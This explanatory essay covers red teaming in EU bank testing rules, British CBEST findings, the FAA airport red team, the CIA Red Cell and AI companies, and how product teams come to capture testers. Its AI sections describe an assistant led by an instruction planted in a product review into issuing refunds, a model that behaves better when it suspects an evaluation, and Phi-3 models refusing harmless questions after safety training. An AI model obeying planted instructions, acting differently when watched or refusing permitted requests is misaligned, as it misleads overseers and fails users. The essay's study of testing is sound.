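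The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes this kind of step-by-step repetition, in which defenders report what they can see as the testers act. It distinguishes attacks that left no trace in the logs, attacks that left a trace nobody noticed, alarms that staff mishandled, and responses that didn't stop the attackers from reaching their goal. The sessions take a lot of preparation, and defenders may find it hard to cooperate with testers they have just spent weeks fighting off.

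Some sessions involve no computers. Managers might discuss how the bank would resume business after criminals had locked its files, a scenario nobody would want to test on the real systems.

### Why attack in secret first?

The session can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the theft without warning, because they knew when the attack was coming and where to look. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for these tests, requires secrecy for the same reason. Security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Inside the bank, only its management and a small "control team" may know about the test, and those involved refer to it by a code name where possible.

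A secret test can show how long the testers go unnoticed, whether an analyst acts on an alarm, and whether the response drives the testers out. It is less useful for finding out why the defenders failed. It also covers only the route the testers took, and if the defenders catch them early, the later steps of that route go untested.

| Question | Secret test | Purple-team session |
|---|---|---|
| Do defenders notice an attack without a warning? | Yes, this is its main purpose | No, because they know about the attack |
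| Why did they miss a particular step? | Only partly, from logs and interviews afterwards | Yes, both sides can check each step |
| Does a repair stop the same attack? | Only if the testers return | Yes, if the defenders can make the repair quickly |
| How would they handle a step that the testers never reached? | No answer | The testers can start from that step |

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because defenders who believe that an attack is real may shut down an important system or call the police. A real attack might also begin during the test, and the defenders might not be able to tell it from the simulated one. In such cases the ECB allows "limited purple teaming", in which the control team reveals some of the test to the defenders, and they and the testers continue it together. In one version, called catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious event to the testers. If the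 testers confirm that they caused it, the defenders let them carry on.

### How European law combines the two

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the financial sector since January 2025. Its *Article 26 Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes* (2022) requires selected institutions to carry out "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers who plausibly threaten the institution and attack the live systems behind its critical or important functions. The authorities can ask for more or fewer tests, depending on the risk.

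The duty covers banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified. It also covers the largest insurers and stock exchanges, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years.

Many of the methods predate the law. The ECB published its TIBER-EU framework (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming) in 2018 and updated it in January 2025. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and the Commission's regulation set out what an institution has to do, while TIBER-EU describes how to do it and is not binding. The table gives the main stages and their legal or usual timing.

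| Stage | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The institution sets up its control team, chooses the functions to test and hires or assigns the testers | It must submit the scope within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies the institution and its likely attackers, and proposes scenarios | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Secret attack | The testers carry out at least three scenarios and report to the control team every week | At least 12 weeks |
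| Replay and purple teaming | Both sides go over what they did, then explore weaknesses and attacks that the testers could not try | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
| Repair plan | The institution gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the expected completion and who is responsible | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both teams' reports are complete |

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can try the later steps. A test that ends with the testers inside the payment system therefore doesn't prove that a criminal could have got there without help. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know which steps the testers completed without a leg-up.

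The closing purple-team exercise used to be optional, and the ECB's earlier *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* offered advice for voluntary use. The 2025 update to TIBER-EU made the exercise mandatory to match the new law, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

At the end, the authority attests that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The bank's repair plan does not have to include a second attack on the repaired system. The purple-team exercise may come too early to check large repairs, since the bank can submit its plan weeks later. Unless supervisors or the bank's own staff check sooner, the first realistic attack on a repair could come in the next test, three years later.

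### When a bank may use its own testers

A permanent red team can carry out some of these tests, but only under certain conditions. The European Union's *Article 27 Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022) requires the authority to approve the use of internal testers. The authority must also verify that the institution has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test.

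The European Commission adds that the team needs a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked for the institution, or for an IT company in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The 12-month rule presumably stops a bank from hiring contractors just before a test and counting them as staff. The bank also has to make sure that lending people to the test doesn't weaken its everyday defences.

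An institution that uses internal testers must bring in external ones for every third test. A mixed team counts as internal, so adding one consultant doesn't satisfy the rule. An institution that tests every three years could go nine years between fully external tests.

Under Article 26, banks that the ECB classifies as significant must use external testers. They can still keep a permanent red team for other work, and the ECB suggests inviting it to the closing purple-team exercise, where it can learn the external testers' methods.

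The firm that supplies the threat intelligence must always be external, even when the testers are internal. That makes it harder for insiders to test only the attacks they already know. But the bank pays the firm, proposes which functions to test, and selects at least three of the firm's scenarios. The authority must approve the scope and the intelligence report, so it can object if the bank has left out something awkward.

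These rules show how far lawmakers trust a bank to test its own defences, but they aren't evidence that external testers find more. The Commission refers several times in its regulation to experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests, but it cites no comparison of what internal and external teams found.

### The same weaknesses every year

The best public evidence about what such tests find comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and two other regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. Its tests also use outside intelligence and target live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets.

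The testers used 469 successful tactics in those tests, or about 36 per test. A tactic here is a type of step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one machine to another. The report omits failed attempts, so the figure can't show how well the firms defended themselves.

The weaknesses were mostly familiar. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Helpdesks did too little to check who was calling. Firms gave accounts more permissions than they needed and failed to separate important systems from the rest of the network. Their monitoring missed the early stages of an attack.

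The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) and *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) describe much the same problems, and the 2023 report already called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue. Several of the problems also resemble what the Pentagon's assessors kept finding in military networks in 2015. The 2025 report blames quick repairs that fix the immediate weakness but not its cause. For example, a bank can delete the spreadsheet that the testers found without giving staff a better place to keep passwords.

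That explanation is plausible, but the reports can't confirm it. They combine the results of whichever firms took part in each cycle, without following any one firm from test to test or giving the share of firms with each weakness. A problem could have become half as common since 2023 and still appear in all three reports. Basic mistakes persist in the sector after ten years of demanding tests, but the evidence doesn't show how many there would have been without the tests.

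In 2023, the regulators found that some firms had networks with strong internal barriers, staff who quickly reported simulated phishing emails, and specialists who removed intruders before they could disrupt an important service. The firms with the most mature security were more likely to disrupt even sophisticated or persistent attackers.

In the 2024 results, some firms detected the testers but couldn't contain them. Some also lacked proper channels for coordinating their response, which can let an intruder follow the defenders' plans. Probably only a secret test would expose these problems, because in a purple-team session the two sides are already talking.

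British regulators also worry that outside testers can become too familiar with a firm. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to hire a different testing company each time and plans to question those that don't. It also wants firms to check both that someone has made each repair and that the repair reduces the risk.

### What an AI company could copy

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, because published work on cybersecurity red teaming leaves out AI components and AI red teaming neglects the ordinary software around them. A real attacker would use whichever route was easier. Against the hypothetical shop whose assistant can issue refunds, that might be planting an instruction in a product review or using a stolen staff password. A purple-team session for that shop would therefore need people who understand the model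 and people who understand the network.

Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt written rules of engagement. Before a test, the testers and the company would agree on its scope, the attacker to imitate, the actions that are off limits, the testers' legal protection, and who will tell other affected companies about a weakness. The testers would have to demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for its seriousness, and the company would have to work with them to fix it.

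One of their examples shows why the last part of the agreement matters. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Britain's financial regulators reduce this risk by publishing the common findings from CBEST every year, without naming the firms. An AI company that keeps its red team's findings to itself may fix its own product but leave its competitors' users exposed to the same flaws.

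Critics of this approach think that AI differs too much from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some want separate bug bounties and reporting centres for AI weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software, and that components that are safe alone can fail when combined.

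The reply works well for agents. If a planted review makes the shop's assistant issue a refund, the logs should record the assistant reading the review and then using the refund tool. The defenders can add an alarm for refunds that no customer requested, and the testers can try again. The shop can also run the attack in secret to see whether its fraud staff notice.

It works less well for harmful advice. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The user has an ordinary account and hasn't broken into anything, so the conversation looks like any other until a person or program judges its content. A bank's attacker usually needs many steps, and the defenders can interrupt any of them. The chatbot's user has the dangerous information as soon as they read the answer, and the company can't take it back by closing the account the next day.

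The question "Did the defenders notice?" therefore has to be split into several. Did the model refuse? If not, did a filter stop the answer before the user saw it? If the filter only flagged the conversation, how soon did a person read it, and what did that person do? The last two questions are closest to what a secret test measures at a bank, and an AI company could use a secret test to answer them too. They don't help with a fault like sycophancy, where no single message may look worth flagging.

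Repairs also differ, because the hypothetical bank's new login alarm leaves the rest of its network much as it was, while retraining a model changes the system that handles every other request. A repair can therefore cause failures elsewhere, as Microsoft found when its safer Phi-3 models refused harmless questions. Testers need to repeat the original attack and also try variations on it, attacks that earlier versions resisted, and ordinary requests that the model should still answer.

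Finding the cause of a weakness is also harder for AI companies. A European bank's repair plan has to explain the root cause of every weakness, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it is often difficult to understand why an AI model fails. An AI company might truthfully report that an attack no longer works without knowing why it worked before. It would then have little basis for predicting which similar attacks still work.

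A bank has to hide a secret test from its staff, but an AI company may also need to keep the model from recognising it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 often suspected that it was in an evaluation. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could distort the results, just as a forewarned security team would. In a purple-team session, a repair could also look successful because the model recognised the attack as a test when it was repeated after the repair.

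The three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI products, which can change every month. The 12-week minimum is more useful to compare with the 10 business days that outside evaluators had for Mythos 5.1. Every extra week of testing before a release might delay the launch, whereas a bank stays open while testers attack it. An AI company could likewise give testers 12 weeks with a product already on sale, without delaying a launch.

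## How can a red team stay independent without being ignored?

A European bank has to respond to its testers' findings, because the law requires a repair plan and a supervisor reads it. Few red teams have that legal backing. Most depend on the organisation they criticise for staff, money and access, and its managers can make them useless either by pressuring them to report only what the managers want to hear or by leaving them alone and ignoring their reports.

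In its 2003 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, saw the trade-off between a red team's independence and its influence as the main difficulty. Its chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

### How red teams fail

According to the Board, a red team may also give up its independence without any pressure, by guessing what its sponsor wants. If a team has too little contact with the people it tests, they may dismiss it as another outside critic.

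The Board also lists simpler failures. Members may not take the job seriously. People on the Board's task force who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective. If someone leaks the findings, leaders may stop trusting the team. A team that plays the enemy may assume the enemy thinks as it does, or may lack the skill to challenge the side it is testing.

A red team needs contact with the people it tests to stay relevant, but that contact also gives them a chance to influence it. Some red teams at America's missile defence organisation had hardly any contact with the builders, and these tended to have little effect on the programme. Others looked for weaknesses in the actual system, which required constantly exchanging detailed information with the builders. The Board's impression was that the organisation had struggled to keep this up, despite good intentions.

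The Board thought that culture might matter most, and that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them. It also wanted "top cover", meaning protection by a senior leader that lets a team report unwelcome results. Leaders should consider those results seriously and in time to act, though they need not accept them. The team needs regular contact with the people it challenges, and members with the right temperament, which many talented people lack. It should start before the money is spent, while its findings can still prevent damage, but attacking too early may kill a promising idea.

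This advice is the judgement of experienced people who looked at a handful of programmes. The Board did not measure how teams with and without these features performed. The Pentagon seems to have been slow to follow the advice. In 2003 the Board asked for a guide to good practice and for military colleges to teach red teaming, and the Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009) repeated both requests. It added that after a surprise, investigators almost always find that somebody had given a warning.

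### The airport red team

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a permanent red team to test airport security under real conditions. Its four to eight members secretly tried to get past security at airports in America and abroad. Airlines were then responsible for screening, which they mostly contracted out, and the FAA's field offices checked the contractors' work. In those checks, FAA staff put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might, according to a letter to the president from the Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers.

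In 1996 the team sent 31 fake bombs through the baggage screening at Frankfurt, and the screeners missed all of them. Bogdan Dzakovic, a former team leader, told the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the team's checkpoint tests in 1998 had roughly reversed the field offices' results (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). Where a field office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team found that they caught about 10%.

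The manager of the FAA's red team reported to the associate administrator for security, who reported to the head of the agency. But the associate administrator also ran the field offices whose results the team contradicted, and so was partly responsible for the problems the team reported.

Dzakovic filed a complaint after the attacks, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) traced what had happened to the team's findings. The team sent headquarters a report of every trip, and headquarters sent summaries to the field offices and letters of correction to the airlines. The field offices were supposed to follow up, but they typically did not see those letters or the airlines' replies. Headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems.

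The FAA also had trouble using the findings to punish airlines. It could fine an airline only on the basis of a test that followed standard rules, which the screening contractors knew in advance. The red team deliberately went beyond those rules, which made its tests realistic but led the FAA to consider the results unsuitable as evidence.

The FAA also did not tell the team what it had done with the results. After Frankfurt, FAA inspectors trained the screeners using X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and a regional manager pressed the German transport ministry for several layers of security. The agency used the results to argue for better detection machines as well. Dzakovic believed that nothing had happened, and the inspector general concluded that the lack of feedback had encouraged the team to believe its managers were ignoring it.

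### Suppression or bad management?

Dzakovic went further and accused managers of suppressing results to protect the airlines. One accusation concerned an August 1999 order to notify FAA staff at an airport before testing its explosives detection machines. Dzakovic says the airports visited on the next two missions both passed every test, and the usual failures returned once the warnings stopped. The team's manager replied that testers had been wasting trips on machines that were out of service. The inspector general found that the overall failure rate rose slightly after the order, which is hard to reconcile with a successful cover-up. But some testers had ignored the order, so the comparison is imperfect.

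The inspector general found no evidence of deliberate suppression. Dzakovic called the investigation superficial and complained that it had left out important witnesses. The Office of Special Counsel accepted the findings as reasonable and concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the team. It also pointed out that passengers were in the same danger whether the cause was deliberate suppression or mismanagement.

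Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security from 1993 to 2000, gives a more favourable account in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn* (2004). The agency analysed the results of its tests and assessments, and presented them to the industry and, in closed sessions, to committees of Congress. Permanent new rules, however, had to go through a slow public process. In 1996, for example, Congress told the FAA to start certifying screening companies, and the agency still had not finished the job by September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's staff, in *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, link such delays to the FAA's conflicting duties to regulate the airlines and to promote them. Even a leader who fully accepted a red team's report would have had trouble making the airlines act on it quickly.

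The FAA might not have prevented the September 11 attacks even if it had listened to its red team. Government auditors had been publishing reports of poor screening for twenty years, so the team was not the only source of warnings. The rules also let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, and better bomb detection would not have stopped a hijacker with a small knife. The case is much better evidence of how an organisation can lose findings than of what acting on them would have changed.

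The FAA disbanded the team after the attacks, and Congress gave airport screening to the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA's secret testers gave screeners immediate feedback, and their office recorded its recommendations and followed up with officials who did not reply. Dzakovic agreed that the TSA was sharing results well but thought its tests were more like an audit than an attack. If he was right, the new team was easier to use partly because it was less like a red team.

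### The CIA's Red Cell

The CIA considered a permanent team of challengers long before it created one. After American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted to build an automatic challenge into their work. His staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal, interviewing the managers whose reports the new body would challenge (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*).

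Most of the managers opposed it. Some thought analysts could handle disagreements better among themselves while writing a report. Others said that a person who plays devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everybody knows it is a role. One official asked what a policymaker could do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to think correct. According to the proposal, managers were generally happiest with the options least likely to have a real effect. The agencies never agreed on a formal body or procedure.

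The Defense Science Board gives an example of dissent that a leader could use. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how to answer a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The State Department had drafted a reply. Robert Kennedy and Ted Sorensen disagreed with it, so the president sent them into another room to write their own, and then signed theirs. He could use their dissent because he had asked for it and they gave him a letter that was ready to send.

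Within two days of the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, had the head of analysis, Jami Miscik, set up a small group called the Red Cell, without waiting for managers to agree. A history of its founding on the blog Isegoria quotes Tenet's instruction: "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable." Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that most of the members were CIA analysts and that they began with terrorist threats. They already knew how the agency reached its usual conclusions, and as insiders they presumably had access to much of the same intelligence.

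The Red Cell had strong backing, but readers had no duty to answer it. The CIA says the Red Cell's memos were meant to provoke thought and were not authoritative assessments. The writers could therefore explore an unlikely idea without first persuading the rest of the agency that it was true, but a reader who disliked the idea could put the memo aside.

The CIA's Red Cell outlasted Tenet, who left in 2004. In WORLD's interview *Red Cell insider*, the former CIA analyst Mark Henshaw still speaks of it as a real part of the agency. But survival is weak evidence of influence, since an organisation may keep a team because it causes no trouble. The Red Cell's work is mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how often its memos changed decisions.

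### Support from the top and resistance below

Micah Zenko, who wrote the book *Red Team*, considers backing like Tenet's essential. He based it on more than 200 interviews with officials, business leaders and independent thinkers, according to a review from NDU Press (2017). The reviewer asks why an organisation needs a special group of mavericks when it could encourage everybody to think critically.

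In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a discussion of his book, Zenko describes how officers at a military headquarters may work beside the same people for 16 to 20 hours a day, all toward the same objective. Few of them can easily tell those colleagues that the plan is wrong. A red team can say so for them, but Zenko warns that this may damage morale and seem to threaten the unit's cohesion.

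A leader's support does not remove that resistance. General James Amos met persistent opposition to red teaming inside the US Marine Corps even as its commandant, according to a War on the Rocks review of Zenko's book. A commandant can order officers to admit a red team to a meeting, but the officers can still withhold information from the team or agree politely and change nothing.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

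Millennium Challenge was a one-off war game that the US Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to test new ways of fighting. It combined computer simulations with exercises by real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force. Early in the game, he sank much of the simulated American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restarted the game under tighter rules. Van Riper gave up command and later complained publicly that the organisers had fixed the result.

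The organisers had a serious argument for the restart. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the US military, said that a force "killed" on the first day would learn nothing from the rest of the game. Thousands of people had gathered for a long and expensive exercise, and there were other ideas to test. An AI company might likewise patch the flaw behind the first successful attack during an exercise, so that the testers can look for others.

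This justifies bringing back the ships, but not preventing the enemy from trying another surprise. The Defense Science Board, which heard about the opposing commander's concerns, concluded that the organisers had promised an experiment with some free play and delivered something closer to a demonstration. They had arranged events so as to rule out free play.

Restrictions on a red team can still be useful if everybody knows about them. The Board understood that the organisers also intended to record when and why they had limited the red team. Readers of that record could see that the American force had won under certain conditions and lost badly without them. Otherwise, the final victory would make the new methods look better than they were.

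The opposing force fought in an exercise run by a command with an interest in the new methods. Van Riper, a retired general, knew how American forces operated, so the red team did not lack knowledge. But the organisers controlled the rules and could change them after an unwelcome result.

Representatives of Joint Forces Command told the Board that red teams should start work earlier, before a command has committed large sums, egos and careers to an idea. They also wanted standards for using red teams and an organisation confident enough to accept criticism. They distinguished an experiment from an exercise, and said that an experiment fails only if nobody learns from it. These are sensible lessons, but the Board doesn't name any method of fighting that the command changed or dropped because the fleet had sunk.

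The early defeat was probably harder to accept because the game was a one-off, with no second game a month later in which to try everything else. A permanent red team could have tried the small boats in a cheap simulation during the planning, when losing the fleet would have set the organisers back by only an afternoon.

### What each safeguard costs

Each of the three teams had something the Board recommends. The airport team had realistic tests, the Red Cell had the director's support, and the opposing force had an able commander. None of these guaranteed that anybody would act on the results. An organisation can add more formal safeguards, but each has a drawback.

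A red team should report to someone who can order repairs and does not have to defend the system being tested. The official who oversees the Navy's submarine red team programme meets both conditions. The airport team reported to an official who had some power to correct problems but also had a record to defend. By the same standard, a red team at an AI company should report to an executive who can delay a launch but is not responsible for the launch date.

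Reporting to senior executives distances a red team from the engineers' work. Executives have little time for technical detail, and engineers who think of the red team as informers may stop showing it unfinished work. The team therefore also needs everyday contact with the engineers, even though its formal reports go to executives. The submarine programme had another advantage, because the Navy's own submarine hunters could use the weaknesses it found, even when they embarrassed another part of the Navy.

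A budget fixed for several years stops managers from punishing an unwelcome report by cutting the team's funds. The submarine programme had stable funding even as its work began with threats from the Soviet Union, turned in the mid-1980s to assessing the intelligence agencies' findings, and later took on terrorism and security in port. The Air Force's red team had the money and authority to run its own field tests, so it could demonstrate a weakness instead of arguing that one existed.

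A fixed budget protects an ineffective team as well as an effective one. It may also become too small if the work grows, as it easily could at an AI company that doubles its number of products in a year. Leaders could review the budget on a set date, so that they do not decide it in the week after an embarrassing finding.

Rotating the members brings in people who do not yet share the team's assumptions. When members leave, they take what they have learned back to their old departments. The Defense Science Board expected most red team members to be temporary, and reported that many considered it the best training they had ever had. But a team that changes too often loses skills and knowledge of earlier attacks. The Transportation Security Administration replaced every former member of the airport team at once, although the inspector general had blamed the managers above them. The Office of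 Special Counsel questioned why the new programme had no use for an experienced tester such as Dzakovic.

Rotation can also make people more cautious. The Board describes an engineer who has to challenge the chief engineer, knowing they will soon work under that person again. Longer terms may help. Henshaw spent three years in the Red Cell, according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*. A small permanent core with temporary members would preserve more knowledge, but the core could still develop blind spots. An organisation could also promise temporary members a choice of jobs afterwards, but it would lose some control over its staff.

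The right to choose targets matters because managers can weaken a red team by keeping it busy elsewhere, without changing its reports. The airport team's founding document did not specify how the team should choose airports, which made later disputes hard to settle. Dzakovic alleged that the team's manager had stopped testing at San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 1998 after a failure there and ordered the team not to return. The manager denied any impropriety, and the files show that the team went back in each of the next three years. Dzakovic replied that return visits to airports were for different kinds of test. Because checking old failures was not part of the team's job, both accounts could be largely true.

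A red team that is free to choose its own targets may pursue whatever its members find most interesting, disrupt a system that people depend on, or attack an idea before its inventors have had time to develop it. A reasonable compromise is to let leaders set most of the programme but reserve some of the team's time for targets that nobody outside the team can veto, within agreed safety limits. At an AI company, the team could spend that time on products already on sale.

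Finally, an organization can require its leaders to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, either promising a repair or rejecting the finding and explaining why. This leaves the decision with them, as the Board intended, but prevents them from dismissing a finding by ignoring it. In 1998 Dzakovic sent a memo about the airport results up the chain of command to the head of the FAA, and says that the administrator never acknowledged it. The Secretary of Transportation did reply, but Dzakovic saw no action afterwards.

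Written replies to the red team's findings take time, so a team that demands one for every small fault will soon annoy people. The replies also create a record that the organisation knew about a danger. A court or a journalist might later obtain that record, so lawyers may press the red team to soften its language or to deliver its worst findings in conversation. Keeping the replies confidential reduces that pressure, but then fewer people will notice if a promised repair never happens.

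A written reply can also become a routine that changes nothing. The FAA sent the airlines letters of correction and the airlines wrote back, yet the screeners went on missing fake bombs. No one was required to retest a checkpoint after the airline said it had solved the problem. The Pentagon's year-round cyber teams included this step in their "find-fix-verify" routine. An AI company could keep a finding open until its red team has retested the version customers are using.

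## How does a product team come to control its red team?

Written replies and retests can only help with findings that a red team has made and reported. A product team can influence what the testers look for and write down, often without meaning to. This influence is called capture, and it can happen in several ways. Office friendships can undermine a red team's independence even when the team has a powerful protector and a secure budget.

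### Five routes to capture

Suppose the shop with the AI assistant hires three permanent red teamers and has advertised a launch on 1 June. The product team is running late, so it hands over the assistant on 22 May instead of 1 May. It also asks the testers to leave out the refund tool because engineers are still changing it. Because the product team controls the schedule and scope, the testers can miss the most dangerous part of the assistant even if they report everything they find.

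A product team can control its red team without threats, through the testers' careers and budget. The head of product pays their salaries and writes their annual reviews. A tester who hopes to become an engineer on the product team can see without being told that delaying the launch won't help their chances.

Friendships and shared goals affect a tester's small decisions. For example, a tester who has had lunch with the engineers for two years might find a data leak on a Friday afternoon. Reporting it as serious would make a friend work through the weekend, so the tester mentions it in a private message and the friend promises to deal with it. Both want the product to succeed, and neither would say they were hiding anything.

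Shared assumptions are harder to notice than pressure from the product team, because they can limit the testing without anyone feeling pressured. For example, testers who helped plan a shopping assistant's defences against instructions planted in product reviews may keep attacking through reviews. Like the engineers, they may think of order records as safe, although those records include delivery notes, where customers can type anything.

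Finally, the product team can control what the report says. It sees the draft first and suggests changes. By the time the chief executive reads the report, "any customer can obtain a refund" has become "refund controls could be strengthened", and the form has no space to record the tester's objection to the new wording.

An outsider will rarely see any of this happen, but can look for the signs in the table. None of them proves capture, since each can have an innocent explanation.

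| Route | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule and scope | Testers get less time with each version, or the newest features are missing from the list of things tested | Automation has made testing faster, or the features are not yet on sale |
| Careers and budget | The product team pays the testers, and critics leave soon after an unwelcome report | A small company has one budget, and people change jobs for many reasons |
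| Friendships and goals | Outsiders repeatedly rate the same weaknesses as more serious than the red team did | The outsiders don't know about other safeguards |
| Assumptions | Users and researchers keep finding kinds of weakness that the red team never tried | Millions of users will find things that no small team could |
| Written record | The public summary is milder than the testers' own accounts, or never mentions a disagreement | Editors removed details that would help attackers |

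*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a product early so it can launch on time. It also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) is more concerned with shared assumptions. It argues that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine, so they may overlook how a child or an elderly person would use a chatbot. It concludes that companies cannot ensure safety by testing their own products. The point about imagination is a good one, but a company can partly address the problem by hiring people from other backgrounds, as Microsoft did when it added a psychologist to its red team. We also can't work out from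 a company's incentives how many weaknesses its internal team will miss.

### Seventeen interviews in China

*Organization Matters* gives a more detailed picture of these pressures. Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li, of Syracuse University, interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it:

- five red teamers employed by technology companies
- three engineers who also did red teaming
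- two testers from outsourcing firms
- one product manager
- five university researchers
- one outside expert on risk and crisis management

The systems they worked on included a shopping platform, a social media bot and a psychological therapy app. The researchers sorted what they heard into themes and identified three "organizational dynamics" that weaken red teaming: resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia.

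Resistance means that people in the organisation oppose or delay the changes a finding calls for. It gets worse when red teaming starts late, because a finding about the basic design then means expensive rework. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. One of the outsourced testers recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. The same tester had worked on a government project in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team.

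The other outsourced tester attacked a weather forecasting system. His team made up disaster warnings and found a way to break in and pause the system's sensors. Leaders at first found the fake warnings entertaining and considered using them to promote the product on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the tester said the defenders had no way to fix it.

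Some researchers use "mediocracy" to mean removing only the worst harms to avoid trouble with regulators. A risk expert who helped test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media company, four testers divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words they had been given. A chatbot could pass a keyword test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary language.

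A red teamer at the shopping platform said the company would avoid being the least compliant in its industry but would aim to be "the second least". The red teamer explained that regulators were unlikely to single the company out and that the safest product would be worse for customers. In these cases, the companies chose to do only the minimum that the authorities required.

A red team suffers from inertia when its surroundings discourage it from looking hard, so it finds little even though the system is unsafe. One of the university researchers said that internal red teamers know how the developers trained a model, so they look for faults in that process and fall into the developers' "defense trap". The risk expert encountered a different restriction when a manager told the red team to use its imagination and skip any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed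 it. But the Pentagon's assessors kept finding weaknesses they had already reported, which suggests that known weaknesses don't always get fixed.

### Contractors came under pressure too

The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but not of how common they are. The 15 people in the main part of the study (after two trial interviews) were a mixed group with an average age of 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers found them through social networks and participants' recommendations, which may have favoured people with a grievance. They did not interview the bosses who gave the hints and orders. The remark about the "defense trap" came from an academic, not from an insider describing their own work. Keyword lists may also matter more in China than elsewhere, because the state there restricts what chatbots may say.

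These examples also give mixed evidence on whether a company should prefer a permanent team. The boss's hint and the order to stop attacking were both directed at outsourced testers. Working for another firm didn't protect them, presumably because that firm wanted to keep its client. A deadline may also have made them easier to control. Near the end of a short exercise, a manager who dislikes a line of attack can delay it until the testers leave, whereas a permanent team can try it again next month.

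Some participants in the study had little standing. One red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns, who would probably have found it hard to tell a senior engineer that a product wasn't ready.

### Less time to test at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, and the cuts affected both staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test o3, then OpenAI's newest model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

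The complaints also concerned which models OpenAI tested. It had tested some "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that its engineers went on developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI had also promised to check whether someone could customise its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. These tests need special data, further training and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models.

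OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The outside evaluator METR has supported part of the story on the record. It received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released that model. It later said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the model would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

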